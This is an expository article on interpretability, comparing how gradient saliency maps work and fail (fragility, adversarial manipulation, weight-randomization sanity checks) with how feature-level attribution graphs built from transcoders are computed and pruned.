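# Do the known failures of saliency maps carry over to feature-level attribution graphs?

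## What gradient explanations and attribution graphs compute

A saliency map explains one output of a neural network by giving a score to each element of the input, such as a pixel of a picture or a token (a word or part of a word) of a text. The score comes from the gradient, which measures how steeply the output rises or falls as that element changes. An attribution graph is a newer kind of explanation, made for language models, that covers a single prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, a set of concept-like units inside the model, and the likely next tokens. Each edge connects two nodes and carries a number for how much one contributes to the other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which was developed at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

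Gradient explanations and attribution graphs are both computed from gradients, which have a poor record as explanations. From 2017 on, researchers found that many saliency maps were fragile, meaning that they changed a great deal when the input was altered in a way that left the model's output almost the same. Some maps also did badly on the model-randomization test, which checks that an explanation changes when random numbers replace the model's learned weights. Whether attribution graphs share these faults depends a good deal on which quantity is differentiated and with respect to which variables.

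### The gradient at the input

Take a network that turns an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ into a score $S_c(x)$ for each possible answer $c$. For an image classifier the answers are classes; for a language model they are next tokens. These raw scores, before the network converts them into probabilities, are its logits. The plainest saliency map is the gradient of one logit:

$$E_i(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

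*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) keeps the sign of the gradient, while the tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) gives the older definition, which takes the gradient's absolute value. The absolute value identifies the pixels where a very small change would affect the output most, but it cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

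The common variant, gradient-times-input, multiplies each gradient by the value of the input element itself:

$$E_i(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For text, the input element is a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The method multiplies each entry of the embedding by the corresponding entry of the gradient, then adds the products to get one score per token.

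The gradient and gradient-times-input measure different things, as a linear example from Ancona and colleagues shows. Suppose a model predicts total capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment looks far more important, because an extra dollar there adds more to the total. If 1,000 dollars go into the first investment and 10 into the second, gradient-times-input gives 1,050 and 100. The first investment now ranks higher because most of the total came from it.

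In a linear model these scores are exact. Deep networks are harder because they have many nonlinear functions between the input and the output, such as the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. By the chain rule, the gradient at a pixel is a sum over every path from that pixel to the output. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it and the slopes of the nonlinear functions it crosses. Those slopes depend on the input. A ReLU's slope is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, so a small change to the input can switch many paths on or off.

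A saliency map also covers only the network's input. It can highlight an influential region, but it doesn't show how the model represents those pixels internally or what it does with them from layer to layer, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Attribution graphs are meant to show these internal steps, which requires better units than pixels or neurons.

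### Features and transcoders

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, at each token position. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Each component only adds its output to the residual stream. The stream at any depth therefore equals the token's embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components, and the construction below relies on this.

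Most neurons in a model's MLPs respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers therefore look for features, which are learned directions in the model's activations that are active on few inputs and often match a concept one can describe. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to find features. Its encoder turns a vector of activations into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector from the nonzero ones. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind an open-source library for making attribution graphs, reports that the list is often at least 32 times as long as the vector. The set of features an SAE learns is called its dictionary.

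A transcoder has the same shape and a different job. It takes the input of an MLP and has to imitate the MLP's output, again with only a few active features:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each feature has an encoder vector, a row of $W_{enc}$, that determines how strongly the feature activates on $x$. It also has a decoder vector, a column of $W_{dec}$, which it scales by its activation and adds to the output.

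Why bother with imitation, when SAEs already give readable features? Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give the reason in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Suppose one SAE feature sits before an MLP and another after it, with activations $z$ and $z'$. The standard score for the contribution of the earlier feature to the later one is $z \cdot \partial z' / \partial z$. That is gradient-times-input again, on a smaller scale, and the derivative runs through all of the MLP's own neurons, so it changes from input to input. With transcoders the signal no longer has to pass through those neurons. The contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token becomes

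$$z \,\left(f_{dec} \cdot f'_{enc}\right)$$

where $f_{dec}$ is the earlier feature's decoder vector and $f'_{enc}$ the later one's encoder vector. Only $z$ depends on the input. The dot product is a constant, fixed once training ends.

The gain seems to come with little loss of readability. In a blind comparison on one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from an SAE. This small sample from one layer supports only the claim that transcoders are about as readable as SAEs.

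Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. An MLP's reconstructed output is the sum of the contributions from features at that layer and all earlier ones. This shortens the graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, whereas the CLT needed only features in the first layer. But the CLT's causal structure differs from the original model's, so if the model performs those seven steps, the CLT's graph leaves them out. CLTs also take a lot of compute to train. Many open-model studies use per-layer transcoders instead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), for example, uses them on the Qwen-3 models, with 163,840 features per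 layer.

The CLT's features use an activation function called JumpReLU instead of ReLU. The encoder vector produces a number called the pre-activation. If this number exceeds a threshold the feature learned in training, it becomes the feature's activation, unchanged. Otherwise, the activation is zero. A feature with a threshold of 1.4 can therefore have an activation of 0 or 1.5, but never 0.5.

### The local replacement model

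The simplest way to use a trained CLT, substituting it for all the MLPs, produces a replacement model too inaccurate to explain particular outputs. The largest such model for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on about half of a set of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by keeping only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Small reconstruction errors in early layers also grow as they pass through later layers.

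So the method builds a repaired version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. It first runs the original model on the prompt and records every activation, then replaces each MLP with transcoder features. At every layer and token position, it adds a constant vector equal to the true MLP output minus the features' combined output. These constants appear in the graph as error nodes. They can increase or decrease the values of other nodes, but they have no inputs and nobody can interpret them.

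Two sources of nonlinearity remain outside the features. One is the attention pattern, the weights that determine how much each position takes from each earlier position. The other is layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before a component uses it. The method freezes the attention weights and the normalization denominators at their values from the recorded run. An attention head still moves information, but as a fixed linear map.

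The local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the original model on the prompt it was built for, by construction. Barez and colleagues stress that this match depends on the frozen attention, the stored normalization values and the error terms, and fails if any of them is missing. These constants would be wrong for another prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Even on the original prompt, matching activations and logits does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms. When the researchers perturbed both models in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers.

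### Edges

The graph has nodes for token embeddings, active features, errors and outputs. A feature has one node for each token position where it is active. The circuit-tracer library creates output nodes for the ten most likely next tokens, or for fewer if fewer already cover 95% of the probability.

An edge runs from a source $s$ to a target $t$, and its weight says how much the source adds to the target's pre-activation. For per-layer transcoders the formula is short:

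$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \; f_{dec,s}^{\top} \; J_{s \to t} \; f_{enc,t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature, $f_{dec,s}$ is its decoder vector and $f_{enc,t}$ is the target's encoder vector. The frozen Jacobian $J_{s \to t}$ is the matrix that maps a vector written at the source's location to its effect at the target's location, with attention patterns and normalization denominators held constant and paths through MLPs excluded. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this form for a model that handles images as well as text. A CLT feature writes to several layers, so its edge is the sum of one such term for each layer it writes to before the target.

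Like the gradient of a saliency map, the frozen Jacobian is a sum over paths, but its paths are much simpler and contain no slopes of MLP neurons. At each layer, the signal either stays where it is in the residual stream, or an attention head carries it to another position, multiplying it by the frozen attention weight and a fixed matrix. Normalization only scales the signal by a constant.

In practice, software computes the edges without ever writing out the matrix. Hanna and Ameisen describe a procedure that places the target's encoder vector at the target's input as if it were a gradient, runs one backward pass through the frozen model, and takes the dot product of the gradient arriving at each upstream node with the vector that node wrote. That vector is the activation times the decoder vector for a feature, the embedding for a token, and the error vector for an error node. One backward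 pass yields all the edges into one target, each computed as gradient times activation.

Because everything between the nodes is now linear, the contributions add up exactly:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

where $h_t$ is the pre-activation of the target and the sum runs over all nodes with an edge into it. (If the transcoder has bias terms, these add a constant that belongs to no source.) The equation concerns the pre-activation only. The threshold comes afterwards, at the node itself, and no edge includes it.

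In a toy example with two-dimensional vectors, two source features sit at the same token as the target feature, one layer below it, and the path from each source to the target is the identity, which passes their vectors on unchanged. The target's encoder vector is (0.8, 0.4) and its threshold is 1.4.

| Source | Activation | Vector it writes per unit of activation | Dot product with (0.8, 0.4) | Edge |
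|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2 | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Error node | – | (−1, −0.25) | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The pre-activation is 2.0 + 0.4 − 0.9 = 1.5. As a check, the three contributions to the residual stream, (2, 1), (0, 1) and (−1, −0.25), add up to (1, 1.75), whose dot product with the encoder vector is also 1.5. Since this exceeds the threshold of 1.4, the feature fires with an activation of 1.5. The features alone would have given 2.4, so the part of the computation that the dictionary failed to capture reduces the pre-activation by more than a third.

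Suppose instead that feature 2 were at an earlier token, and that an attention head copied its vector to the later token, scaled only by the attention weight of 0.25. Its edge would shrink from 0.4 to 0.1. The graph would show the 0.1, but not why the attention weight was 0.25.

That omission can be serious. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier token "Sally", which is correct but nearly useless because it leaves out why the model attended to that token. The model did so because "Aunt" came just before it, and this step happens entirely inside the attention pattern. They concede that in many such cases their graphs explain essentially nothing. The limitation remains common. For example, *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training CLTs and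 computing graphs from them, still freezes attention and lists attention attribution as a next step.

### Influence and pruning

A full graph is too large to inspect. Around a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The method therefore ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and removes most of them.

The ranking takes the absolute value of every edge and then divides the edges into each node by their total, so that every node's inputs sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. (This is the usual symbol, though the entries are no longer the signed edge weights from before.) An entry of $A$ gives the strength of a one-step connection, an entry of $A^2$ the combined strength of all two-step paths, and so on. Influence adds up paths of every length:

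$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A node's score is its entry in the row of $B$ that belongs to the output token, or an average over several output tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

In the toy case, the absolute edges to the target feature from feature 1, feature 2 and the error node are 2.0, 0.4 and 0.9. Dividing by their total, 3.3, normalizes them to 0.61, 0.12 and 0.27. Suppose the target feature supplies half of the normalized input to the output, feature 1 supplies 0.2 directly, and some other feature supplies the remaining 0.3. Feature 1's influence on the output is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.61, or about 0.50. The influence of the target is 0.50, the other feature 0.30, the error node 0.14 and feature 2 0.06.

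Pruning sorts the nodes by this score and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total, by default about 80%. It then sorts the edges by their normalized weight times the influence of their target, and keeps the top ones until they account for about 98% of the total. If the five nodes above were the whole graph, pruning would remove the error node and feature 2. The target feature would then have a single incoming edge of 2.0, although its pre-activation was 1.5. The exact sum holds for the full graph but generally not after pruning.

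With the default settings, Ameisen and colleagues report that pruning leaves about ten times fewer nodes and 500 times fewer edges, while the share of the behavior that the graph explains falls by about 20%. They acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary and were chosen by hand to balance completeness and legibility. The influence score has better support. Over 20 prompts, they switched off features one at a time and measured how much the downstream features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the graph's influence scores was 0.72. However, the score does not account for sign, so a node that suppresses the answer counts as much as one that promotes it, and two strong contributions that cancel each other both rank high.

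Selection also happens before and after this step. To save memory, Hanna and Ameisen computed incoming edges only for the 7,500 most influential feature nodes of each graph. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so people usually label the features by hand and merge similar ones into groups. In one of the original case studies, the model had to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different cases and contexts, and the researchers merged them because only the initial D mattered for this prompt.

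### Where the two computations part

Saliency maps and attribution graphs differ most visibly in their units. A saliency map scores pixels or tokens, which exist regardless of the explanation method. Most nodes of an attribution graph are features from a separately trained dictionary, so a different dictionary would give different nodes for the same model and prompt.

The two methods also differ in what they hold constant during differentiation. A saliency map uses a gradient that includes the local slope of every nonlinear step in the network. An attribution graph computes its edges with a backward pass that treats attention patterns and normalization denominators as constants and stops at the MLP outputs, so the gradient passes through no nonlinear steps. The graph represents the MLPs' nonlinearity in its nodes, where it determines which features are active, and leaves out the nonlinearity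 that attention contributes.

A saliency map also has a single target, one logit, and takes a single backward pass. An attribution graph has a target for each output and each feature it traces back from, often thousands in total, and gives each target its own exact breakdown. The explanation people read is a chain of these breakdowns, so its reliability depends on how well they combine as well as on each one.

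Finally, a saliency map normally shows a score for every element of the input, while a displayed attribution graph shows only what remains after the influence ranking and two thresholds. A node can therefore disappear because its score fell just below a cutoff, even if its edges hardly changed.

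## How saliency maps failed, and why

Fragility and insensitivity to the learned weights have different causes and affect different methods. The plain gradient was fragile but depended heavily on the weights, while some methods designed to give cleaner pictures depended much less on the weights. Later work corrected parts of both findings.

### Fragile maps

Saliency maps can be fragile even for a function of two inputs, such as $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$. At the point (1.00, 0.99) the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), because only $x_1$ affects the output there. At (0.99, 1.00) the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each input by 0.01 has moved all the credit from $x_1$ to $x_2$. Gradient-times-input has the same problem, changing from (1.00, 0) to (0, 1.00). A ReLU network can compute this function exactly, since $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1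 - x_2)$, and the gradient flips where the ReLU switches off.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for the same effect in image classifiers. They took 512 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, that a network called SqueezeNet had classified correctly. For each photograph they computed three maps, using the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input (such as a blank or average image) to the actual image, then multiplies by the difference between the two. DeepLIFT sends differences from a reference input, rather than gradients, backward through the network.

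In their mildest test, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. For all three methods, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30% on average. This overlap can be low even when two maps look similar, because it counts a shift to the neighboring pixel as a complete miss. In an appendix, they note that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, although small areas within them were sensitive.

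Deliberate changes did much more damage. Each attack took 300 small steps in whichever direction most increased a chosen measure of change in the map. It kept every pixel close to its original value and accepted only images with the same predicted label. On a photograph that the network labeled "trailer truck", one such attack moved the focus of the map to the cloud above the truck. The network's confidence in its answers hardly changed. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack, but the attacks worked on it too.

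Ghorbani and colleagues explained the effect with second derivatives. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score $S$ (the Hessian), then a small change $\delta$ to the input changes the gradient by approximately

$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

In a linear model $H$ is zero, and the gradient is the same for every input. Fragility therefore requires something nonlinear between the input and the score. It also tends to grow with the number of inputs. For a single nonlinear unit, $S = g(w^\top x)$, each gradient changes relative to its old value by

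$$\frac{w^\top \delta \; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

An attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign makes $w^\top\delta$ equal to $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If $w$ has length 1 and its $d$ entries are equal in magnitude, $w^\top\delta$ is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. At 224 by 224 pixels it is about 388, so the same invisible change per pixel has seven times the effect. In experiments, small CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than ImageNet photographs, which is consistent with this calculation but is limited evidence for it.

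The single unit only partly models the failure. All its gradients grow or shrink by the same proportion, so the ranking of the pixels never changes. Changing the ranking requires several units that switch at different places, as in the max function. The attack on the single unit also changes the output, whereas in deeper networks an attack can change the map with little effect on the output. In tests on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that most changes the map can be close to perpendicular to the direction that most changes the prediction.

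Ghorbani and colleagues say the map isn't wrong. A gradient measures the network's sensitivity at one exact input, and it is correct both before and after the change because the network behaves differently at the two points. Likewise, the gradient of the max function can be (1, 0) at one point and (0, 1) at a nearby one, and both are right. This becomes a problem when a reader wants to know more than local sensitivity. A doctor who asks which part of a scan supports a diagnosis expects the same answer for two scans that look identical, and the gradient doesn't guarantee it.

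### Curvature and smoothing

How far could someone push such a manipulation? Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose a target map in advance and searched for a small change to the picture that would produce it. With $h$ for the map, $h^t$ for the target and $g$ for the network's outputs, they minimized

$$\|h(x_{adv}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{adv}) - g(x)\|^2$$

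where $x_{adv}$ is the altered picture and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the search penalizes changes in the output. One altered picture had a map that spelled out a sentence announcing the manipulation. In the main experiments they used the map of one random photograph as the target for another, 100 times for each of six explanation methods, on a network called VGG-16. The classification never changed, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001. They got comparable results on three other architectures.

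The search needs one trick. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and give the search no direction to follow. Both research groups replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search, then confirmed that the altered pictures worked on the original network. The approximation is the softplus function:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

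A large $\beta$ makes it nearly identical to a ReLU, and a small $\beta$ rounds off the corner.

The geometry in the paper's title concerns the surface formed by all inputs with the same output. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface. If a short step along the surface turns the gradient sharply, the surface must bend sharply. For two points $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface, and with the gradient $n$ scaled to length 1, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

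$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{max}|\; d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d(p, p_0)$$

where $\lambda_{max}$ is the strongest curvature in the neighborhood, $d$ is the distance along the surface and $C$ is a constant that depends on the weights. The theorem covers softplus networks. As $\beta$ grows and the network approaches a ReLU network, the bound grows without limit and rules nothing out. For the max function, the inputs with output 1 form an L-shaped line, and the two points of the example lie on either side of its corner.

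The bound also suggests a remedy, computing the map on a copy of the network with softplus functions and a small $\beta$. The smoothed max function is $x_2 + \mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x_1 - x_2)$, and its gradients at the two points are as follows.

| $\beta$ | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | (1.000, 0.000) | (0.000, 1.000) |
| 100 | (0.731, 0.269) | (0.269, 0.731) |
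| 1 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) |

At $\beta = 1$ the flip has practically disappeared. But the map now gives each input half the credit, although only one of them determines the original output at either point. Smoothing makes the map more stable because the map now explains a different function, whose value at the first point is about 1.69 instead of the original network's 1.00.

In practice, with $\beta$ around 1, Dombrowski and colleagues recovered the original maps from manipulated pictures, and the smoothed method remained substantially harder to manipulate even when the attack targeted it directly. SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the maps of noisy copies of a picture, gave similar protection but took more computation, since it typically needs 10 to 50 copies. Dombrowski and colleagues also proved that, for a network with one layer, averaging gradients over a suitable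 kind of noise is equivalent to smoothing the ReLU.

### Randomizing the weights

Saliency maps can look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in a picture and involves no trained network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues therefore asked whether a map would look any different if the network had learned nothing.

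Their cascading test replaces the weights of the top layer, next to the output, with random numbers and recomputes the map. It then randomizes the next layer down as well, and so on to the input. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a large image classifier. A layer-by-layer version randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others at their learned values. A separate test randomizes the training labels instead of the weights, so the network has to memorize them. The researchers trained each of these networks to more than 95% accuracy on its training pictures, but it did no better than guessing on new ones. If a map reflects what a network has learned about pictures and labels, this network's map should differ from that of a normally trained one.

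Ordinary gradients and Grad-CAM passed these tests, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, where the network applies many small filters across the whole picture. It averages the gradient over each filter's output, uses the averages as weights to sum the outputs, and sets negative totals to zero. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever the backward signal passes through a ReLU, which gives crisp, attractive maps. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map.

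For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients still showed a recognizable outline of the bird after several stages of randomization. The rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomization stayed high if one ignored the signs of the scores, but with the signs included, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

This happens because the method multiplies the gradient by the input. Suppose four pixels have the values (0, 0, 0.9, 0.8), a trained network gives the gradients (3, −2, 1, −1), and a random one gives (−1, 4, −2, 1). The products are (0, 0, 0.9, −0.8) and (0, 0, −1.8, 0.8). Without the signs, both maps show the same object on an empty background, even though the gradients are unrelated. The effect was especially strong on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose background pixels are all zero.

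A network's architecture can also make edges appear in a saliency map without any learning. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is constant in uniform areas and changes at edges, so edges stand out in the map.

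### Backward rules that lose information

Guided Backprop failed where the plain gradient passed, although the two methods differ by only one rule. Let $R$ be the backward signal that arrives at a ReLU, and $y$ the ReLU's input on the forward pass. The plain gradient sends back $R$ if $y$ was positive and zero otherwise. Guided Backprop also requires $R$ to be positive.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out the consequence for a small convolutional network with random weights, consisting of an input, one layer of filters with ReLUs and an output layer. The filters look at small patches of the picture. For each patch, the backward pass adds up the filters that responded to it, each multiplied by its weight to the chosen output. A random filter responds only if it points roughly in the direction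 of the patch, so the responding filters resemble the patch on average. In the plain gradient, the output weights are positive as often as negative. The resemblances cancel, and the map is noise. Guided Backprop removes the negative weights, nothing cancels, and the sum is approximately the patch itself. Repeated for every patch, this redraws the picture:

$$s_k(x) \approx x$$

for every output $k$. The index $k$ appears only on the left-hand side, so the map is the same for "cat" as for "truck".

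Patch size matters because a moderate number of random filters is enough to reconstruct a small patch. In a network where every unit sees the whole picture, Nie and colleagues found that even 70,000 units gave a worse reconstruction than 64 filters in the convolutional network.

In a trained network, Guided Backprop redraws only part of the picture, because the filters ignore some patches, such as those without edges. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left the rest random. Once the convolutional layers had their trained weights, the map looked almost the same whether the final layers were trained or random. So Guided Backprop depends on learned weights, but hardly at all on those in the final layers, which turn the network's internal description of the picture into a choice of class.

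They also made a change to a picture of a panda that was too small to see but made VGG-16 label it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, as it should when the decision changes, but the Guided Backprop map stayed nearly the same. A test of stability alone would have ranked Guided Backprop higher because its map did not reflect the changed decision.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found related trouble in a larger family of methods, including several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with a quantity called relevance at the chosen output and distributes it backward, layer by layer, to the pixels. Under one popular rule, each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. Each layer then acts as a matrix $Z_l^+$ with no negative entries, and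 the map is the product of all these matrices with a starting vector $v$ that selects the output:

$$r = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+ \, v$$

Apart from some special cases, the product of non-negative matrices from a convergent sequence approaches a rank-one matrix $c\,\gamma^\top$ as more matrices are multiplied, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are fixed vectors. Multiplying this matrix by any starting vector $v$ gives $c\,(\gamma^\top v)$, a multiple of $c$. The choice of output therefore affects only the scale of the map and sometimes its sign, and normalizing the map for display removes the scale. Geometrically, the columns of the first matrix span a cone. Each further multiplication produces non-negative mixtures of those columns, which stay inside the cone, and the cone narrows until it is practically a line.

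The narrowing is fast, even in a simple example network with two neurons per layer. Every layer distributes relevance with the same matrix, whose columns are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). The table gives the relevance of the two input neurons, starting from each of two outputs.

| Layers | Map for output 1 | Map for output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
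| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

After one layer the two outputs have clearly different explanations. After five, nobody could tell them apart in a picture.

Sixt and colleagues confirmed the effect on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet images. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The affected methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In a more direct test, they started the backward pass from two unrelated random vectors and measured how closely the results aligned as the pass moved toward the input. The cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the altered rules, but not for gradient-times-input.

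DeepLIFT is the instructive exception. It also alters the backward pass, but it passed every test, because positive and negative relevance can influence each other on the way down. When Sixt and colleagues removed that mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the rest. What does the damage is the separation or removal of signs at layer after layer, and a changed backward rule need not involve that. (Guided Backprop does not fit the theorem exactly, since it decides what to drop according to the signal itself and so is not a plain product of matrices. The analysis by Nie and colleagues covers that case.)

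Sixt and colleagues also confirmed that a bug in the original sanity-check code had kept the Guided Backprop maps identical even after early layers were randomized. With the bug fixed, randomizing those layers does change the maps, which fits the finding by Nie and colleagues that the convolutional weights matter. The maps still stay the same when only the last layer is randomized, so the failure is real but narrower than first reported.

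Some researchers tried to repair the methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) introduced a competition among labels, which uses the gradients of all the logits to remove pixels that seem irrelevant to the chosen label. With this change, both gradient-times-input and LRP passed the sanity checks. But passing can be superficial. Sixt and colleagues examined a related repair, which subtracts the map for all other classes from that of the chosen class. This made the result more specific to the class, but the backward pass still converged to a single direction.

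### Objections to the randomization test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) criticized the choice of images in the randomization test. An MNIST image contains one digit and nothing else, so a good map might highlight the digit whether the network is trained or random. The similarity between the maps would then come from the task and would not be evidence about the method.

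So they built tasks in which a trained network has to rely on a particular part of the image. In one, each image combined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The maps of the trained network highlighted the espresso, while those of a random network highlighted both halves. This was true of both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop, so both methods passed on these tasks.

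Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists mainly of example pictures, and it doesn't contradict the theory. They compared a fully trained network with a fully random one, and Guided Backprop does respond to trained convolutional filters. Their result shows that Guided Backprop's output depends on the model, but it doesn't answer the more specific criticism that the method is insensitive to the last layers.

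Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* with a conflict between two kinds of test. An occlusion test covers the highest-scoring parts of a picture and measures how quickly the network's confidence in its answer falls. When they ran it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using blurred patches as the cover, Guided Backprop and several forms of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients. The cascading test had favored the gradient methods over Guided Backprop.

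They traced part of the conflict to noise. SSIM depends on how strongly two maps vary together from pixel to pixel, and two patterns of unrelated noise do not vary together, so a method that returned random dots would get a nearly perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look much like noise, which helps them in this test whether or not they explain the model.

Randomization also leaves much of the network's behavior in place. Many networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, as a transformer's residual stream does. In a ResNet-34 with one randomized layer, Binder and colleagues found that the 1,000 logits still correlated strongly with their original values. A faithful map should change little in that case, because the model's behavior has changed little. The effect is weaker in networks without skip connections. The cascading test starts at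 the top, so the large activations in the layers below remain and usually still dominate the output. A theorem in the paper covers two groups with the same number of activations, one group at least ten times as strong as the other. Random weights have at most about a 3% chance of giving the weaker group the larger positive contribution.

Binder and colleagues did not reject the principle that a change in the weights should change the explanation. They concluded that the test can show only whether randomization had an effect, and that researchers should not rank methods by how much their maps change. They also stressed that the signs of the scores matter, citing an earlier reply in which Sundararajan and Taly found that integrated gradients pass the cascading test if the signs are kept.

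Nearly all of this work used images. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, ran the cascading test on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify sentences as positive or negative, and compared the results with Inception's. They computed integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input. For images, the version with the multiplication kept the picture's structure throughout, while the version without it looked random from about the third stage on. For text, both versions lost nearly all similarity to the original map right away.

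Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain that an embedding has no outline to carry over. A token's score also sums the products for every entry of its embedding, so positive and negative products can cancel. An image map keeps a separate product for each pixel, so the input's pattern remains visible. The contrast between text and images may come partly from the measurements, though. The researchers used SSIM for images and cosine similarity, which accounts for signs, for text. When they used a rank correlation on the images, it dropped to near zero for both versions there too. The experiments were also small, with about ten examples and ten random trials per layer. Still, they show that we can't assume a failure seen in image maps will recur in text.

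### When each failure occurs

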